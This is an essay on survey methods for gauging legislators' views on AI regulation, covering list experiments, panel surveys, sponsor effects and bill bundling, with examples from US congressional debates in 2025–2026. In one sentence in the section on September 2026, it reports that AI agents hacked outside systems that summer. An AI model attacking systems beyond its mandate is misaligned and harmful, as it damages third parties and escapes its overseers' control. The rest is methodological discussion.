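Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that looks good to others. On AI, which answer looks good depends on the audience. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) also quoted the senior Democrat on one committee, who said of Coxon, "I think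 he's wrong," but only on condition of anonymity.

Republicans had a reason to lean the other way, because President Trump had called the issue a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, publicly disputed that description. But Tillis was retiring and had no primary election to fear. Two anecdotes cannot show how common such caution is. If it is common in both parties, surveys will exaggerate how much the parties disagree.

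Some policymakers may answer surveys strategically to gain leverage in a negotiation. An aide whose senator would settle for voluntary testing may tell a pollster that the office wants licensing, hoping that high reported support for licensing will push companies to accept the tests. A senator who would eventually accept a bill may say no while there are still concessions to win. Other answers depend on conditions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state AI laws if the federal standard is too weak, Roll Call reported. A yes-or-no answer about overrides would leave out that condition.

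Respondents also react to who sends the survey. LaCasse (2026) noted in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass AI safety legislation. If the company had attached a questionnaire, some aides might have answered to win its goodwill and others to frustrate it.

Researchers can sometimes avoid these problems by asking respondents about other people. In a 2016 survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, over 80 percent of senior congressional aides rated constituents' opinions or messages as extremely or very important to their advice. That answer also reflects best on the aides, so the researchers asked which considerations other offices had raised when trying to persuade them, reasoning that those offices would choose arguments that worked. Answers to the two questions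 were strongly related. This is only mildly reassuring, since offices may also prefer respectable arguments when they lobby each other.

### The list experiment

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive opinion or act is without any respondent having to admit to it. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used one to study campaign money, asking aides how many of the people or groups on a list had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. Half the aides saw four items: a business representative, a union representative, an aide from their own party and an aide from the other party. The rest saw the same four plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Each aide gave only a number, so the researchers could not tell which items the aide had counted.

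The estimated share of aides to whom the sensitive item applies is

average count with the sensitive item − average count without it.

The averages were 3.30 and 2.84, a difference of 0.454 before rounding. From this, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues concluded that about 45 percent of senior aides had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution.

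The item was weaker than that. An aide can gain "a new perspective" by learning a fact and still recommend the same vote. The group may also have changed the aide's mind with a good argument that would have worked without the money.

The 45 percent estimate is also very uncertain. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 27 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to 98 percent. A two-tailed test gives a p-value of 0.098, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also report a one-tailed test for a positive difference, which gives 0.049. That choice is defensible because the share of aides can't be negative, but the test supports only the claim that some aides had this experience.

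List experiments are imprecise because the harmless items add noise. The standard error is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their counts. Those counts vary mostly because some aides talk to many more people than others, which has nothing to do with campaign money. A direct question to the same 101 aides would have had a standard error of about 5 points. Put another way, the list experiment was about as precise as a direct question to three or four randomly chosen aides who all told the truth.

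A list experiment is less precise than a direct question, so it is worth using only if enough people would lie when asked directly. Judged by average squared error, it would beat a direct question to these 101 aides only if dishonest answers shifted the direct result by more than about 27 points. With 1,000 aides, the threshold falls to about 8 points. But Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues invited only about 1,050 people, the senior aides in every office in Congress. Even if all of them had answered, the list experiment would have had a margin of error of about 16 points.

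The method also assumes that the extra item does not change how people answer the others and that people count honestly. An aide to whom all five items apply would lose the method's protection by answering "five", so they may say "four" instead. This was a real risk here because aides who saw only the four harmless items counted almost three of them on average. Researchers can reduce the risk by including an item that applies to almost nobody.

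In a list experiment on AI, a researcher could add the statement "Warnings that AI will kill everyone are exaggerated" to four statements about uncontroversial technology policy. The researcher could improve precision by using two lists, with the statement on one list for half the aides and on the other for the rest. Averaging the two estimates would cut a standard error of 27 points to about 19 if their errors were independent, which is still far too large to detect a difference between the parties.

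### Anonymity and neutral sponsors

Promising respondents anonymity should reduce social desirability bias, because it removes the penalty for an embarrassing answer, and it does not make survey estimates less precise. It does less to prevent answers meant to influence the debate, and could even encourage them, because nobody can hold an anonymous aide to a position.

A neutral sponsor gives aides less reason to answer strategically, since they can't as easily guess how it will use the results. To measure how much the sponsor matters, a university and a campaign group could run a survey together, randomly choose which of their names each aide sees on the first page, and disclose both at the end. If aides who saw the campaign group's name reported 15 points more support for licensing than those who saw the university's, readers would have reason to distrust polls that such groups run alone.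 The invitation would have to be the same for everyone, or the name could also affect who opened the survey.

### State legislators' agreement and their votes

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to want to start regulating AI. The same paper traces how three states passed AI laws. The parties agreed on some of these laws and fought over others.

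| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about algorithms that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI analyses job interview videos | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to interview | A small group of Republicans opposed |
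| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their own algorithms for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans split |

Colorado's law making insurers test their algorithms resembles the survey's item on required risk assessments. The parties did not differ significantly on that item, but they split completely when Colorado's legislature voted on the bill. Unlike the survey item, the bill named an industry and a kind of harm. Witnesses from ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour.

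A year later, some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted to restrict facial recognition. Their general attitude to AI regulation can hardly explain both votes. Jacobson and colleagues point to the witnesses, among other things. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The bill covered schools as well as the police, which may have kept it from becoming another fight about crime. With so few cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

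Idaho's unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of legislators' views of AI than it seems. The original bill would have required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, and it barely got out of committee. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped that requirement and kept the one on transparency. A trade association of bail insurers had helped draft the bill. Its members earn money when defendants need bail, and the algorithms threatened their business by helping courts release people without it. A legislator could support the bill to protect the bail industry, to limit government use of AI or to help defendants challenge an algorithm.

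Jacobson and colleagues say this kind of agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a mild rule because it prevents a stricter one or gives a use of AI the state's implicit approval, while Democrats may accept it as a first step. In Illinois, the agreement weakened within two years, when the legislature moved from rules on telling applicants about AI to rules on collecting data on their race.

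This is only a rough test of whether answers predict votes, because four of the five votes took place before the survey and the respondents came from 44 states. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe party conflict that stopped a bill from passing. The survey's general questions were misleading, but answers to some of its narrower questions did match the votes. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to support formal regulation and much less willing to expand government capacity.

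### One vote on several proposals

In 2025, a Republican tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues recount in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, hours before passing the bill.

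The 99 senators who voted against the moratorium included Ted Cruz, who had championed it. Once a provision is sure to lose, its supporters gain little by voting for it, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed it. A little over a year later, Cruz and other senators were negotiating over a bill whose draft would again override state AI laws, this time in exchange for federal safety rules. A survey taken a week before the 2025 vote would probably have found many more than one senator in favour of a moratorium. That result would have reflected senators' opinions more accurately than the vote did, but it would have been a poor prediction of how they voted.

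If the moratorium had stayed in the bill, senators who disliked it would have had to weigh it against tax cuts and spending they wanted. Legislators face the same tradeoff on a smaller scale with AI bills. The House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks but also override state laws on AI development for three years. The override has made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call.

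Asking policymakers about each part of a bill separately does not show how many would vote for the whole bill. Suppose 65 of 100 senators favour federal safety rules and 55 favour overriding state laws. If senators vote yes only when they like both parts, a bill combining them could get from 20 to 55 votes, depending on how far the two groups overlap. If each senator will accept a disliked part to get a favoured one, the bill could get from 65 to 100. Researchers therefore need to ask about the whole bill as well as its parts.

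### Leaders, committees and the president

Party leaders decide which votes take place, and they also influence how members vote. In the 2016 survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, 55 percent of Democratic aides but only 21 percent of Republican aides said that information from their party's leaders was extremely or very important in shaping their advice. The figures are ten years old and come from a time when Republicans in Congress were badly divided. If the difference has lasted, Democratic leaders will have more influence than Republican leaders over what aides recommend on AI bills.

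A committee chair can hold up a bill without opposing its aim. In late September 2026, Cruz told Everett and Gold that he wanted to move forward with an AI safety bill and was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on one. That same week, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent. Warner's office told Belmore that Cruz was the senator who objected. A poll that asked whether Congress should pass "an AI safety bill" might have counted both men as supporters.

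Committee members also have their own powers to protect. Solender reported that some House members privately objected to a proposed select committee on AI because it could clash with existing committees. These members may want AI regulated just as much as the proposal's backers do. The anonymous lawmaker who thought Coxon was wrong supported the select committee because it would spare the lawmaker's staff from learning so much about AI.

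A bill the president opposes needs more votes, because Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A senator who would vote for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill if the president were willing to sign it might see little point in angering Trump over a bill he would veto.

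Members' views still matter despite these pressures. Leaders have less reason to block a bill that most of their own members want, and 218 representatives can force a House vote by signing a discharge petition. Surveys are most useful for showing whether such a majority exists, provided they also measure how much each member cares about the issue. A representative who only mildly favours AI testing is unlikely to sign a petition against the Speaker's wishes.

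### How September 2026 dated the polls

Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September, after four months at Anthropic, and several current employees publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. On Thursday, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated them.

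The resignation was probably not the only cause. AI agents had already hacked outside systems that summer, and the Senate bill built on one that two of the negotiators, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Coxon's warning may have changed some members' opinions, but it may also have prompted members who were already worried to act.

The leaders moved much less. On 15 September, Speaker Mike Johnson said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Thune, the Senate majority leader, was unsure whether his own bill would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled.

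A survey in August would have missed the alarm, and one in the second week of September would have recorded it at its height. Neither would necessarily reflect opinion in December. If a survey runs for several weeks, the first and last respondents may be reacting to different news. A researcher with a survey under way on 8 September could have compared answers from before and after Coxon's post, but people who reply at once may differ from those who need two reminders.

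The membership of Congress then changed, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). They plan a "flood" of AI legislation, according to AsiaOne (*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to proceed (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

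Support in a chamber can rise even if nobody changes their mind. If three of ten departing senators supported a testing bill and eight of their successors support it, the bill gains five supporters. A poll of the old Senate can still be useful for the members who stayed, if the pollster kept their answers separate.

### Interviewing the same people again

A panel survey interviews the same people more than once. Unlike two separate samples, it can show who changed their mind, and it measures the overall change more precisely. If n people answer twice and support stays near p, the margin of error for the change is roughly

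1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n),

where r is the correlation between their first and second answers. With two separate samples of 100 aides and support near 50 percent, r is zero and the margin is about 14 points. With a panel of 100 and a correlation of 0.8, it is about 6. A panel first interviewed in August 2026 could have detected a 10-point rise in support for AI testing after Coxon's warning, and separate samples of the same size probably could not.

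Three interviews can also help separate real changes of opinion from careless answers. Under a simple model in which careless errors are equally common each time, the reliability of the answers is

r₁₂ × r₂₃/r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. If all three correlations are 0.6, it is 0.6, which means that people answer carelessly but their opinions are stable. If the correlation between the first and third interviews is only 0.36, the reliability is 1, and people are really changing their minds. A campaigner would want to know which, because real changes might continue until the vote, while careless answers would mostly cancel out.

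Panels of congressional staff would lose many people when members leave office, and those who stayed in the panel might be unusually interested in AI. Repeated questions could also prompt aides to read about a bill they would otherwise have ignored. Researchers can check for both problems by adding new respondents in each round and comparing their answers with the panel's.

### Matching answers to votes

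The most direct test is to record what legislators say they will do and then see how they vote. Vote Smart, a non-profit, asks candidates for Congress and state legislatures where they stand on many issues and publishes their answers by name, so researchers can compare those answers with roll-call votes.

As with simulated legislators, a high rate of correct predictions from survey answers means little unless it beats a forecast based on party. Suppose 100 legislators are asked how they will vote on an AI bill. Eighty say they will vote with most of their party, and 76 of them do. The other 20 say they will break with it. If 15 of those 20 follow through, their answers predict 91 of the 100 votes correctly, while a forecast based only on party predicts 81. If only five follow through, the party forecast is more accurate, with 91 correct predictions to the survey's 81.

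When a survey publishes answers by name, candidates know that opponents will read them, so they have a strong incentive to shade their opinions or refuse to reply. But publication also makes it politically harder to vote the other way later. An anonymous survey is therefore better for learning what members privately think about superintelligence, while a short list of public commitments may be more useful than a larger anonymous poll for estimating how they will vote on a particular bill.
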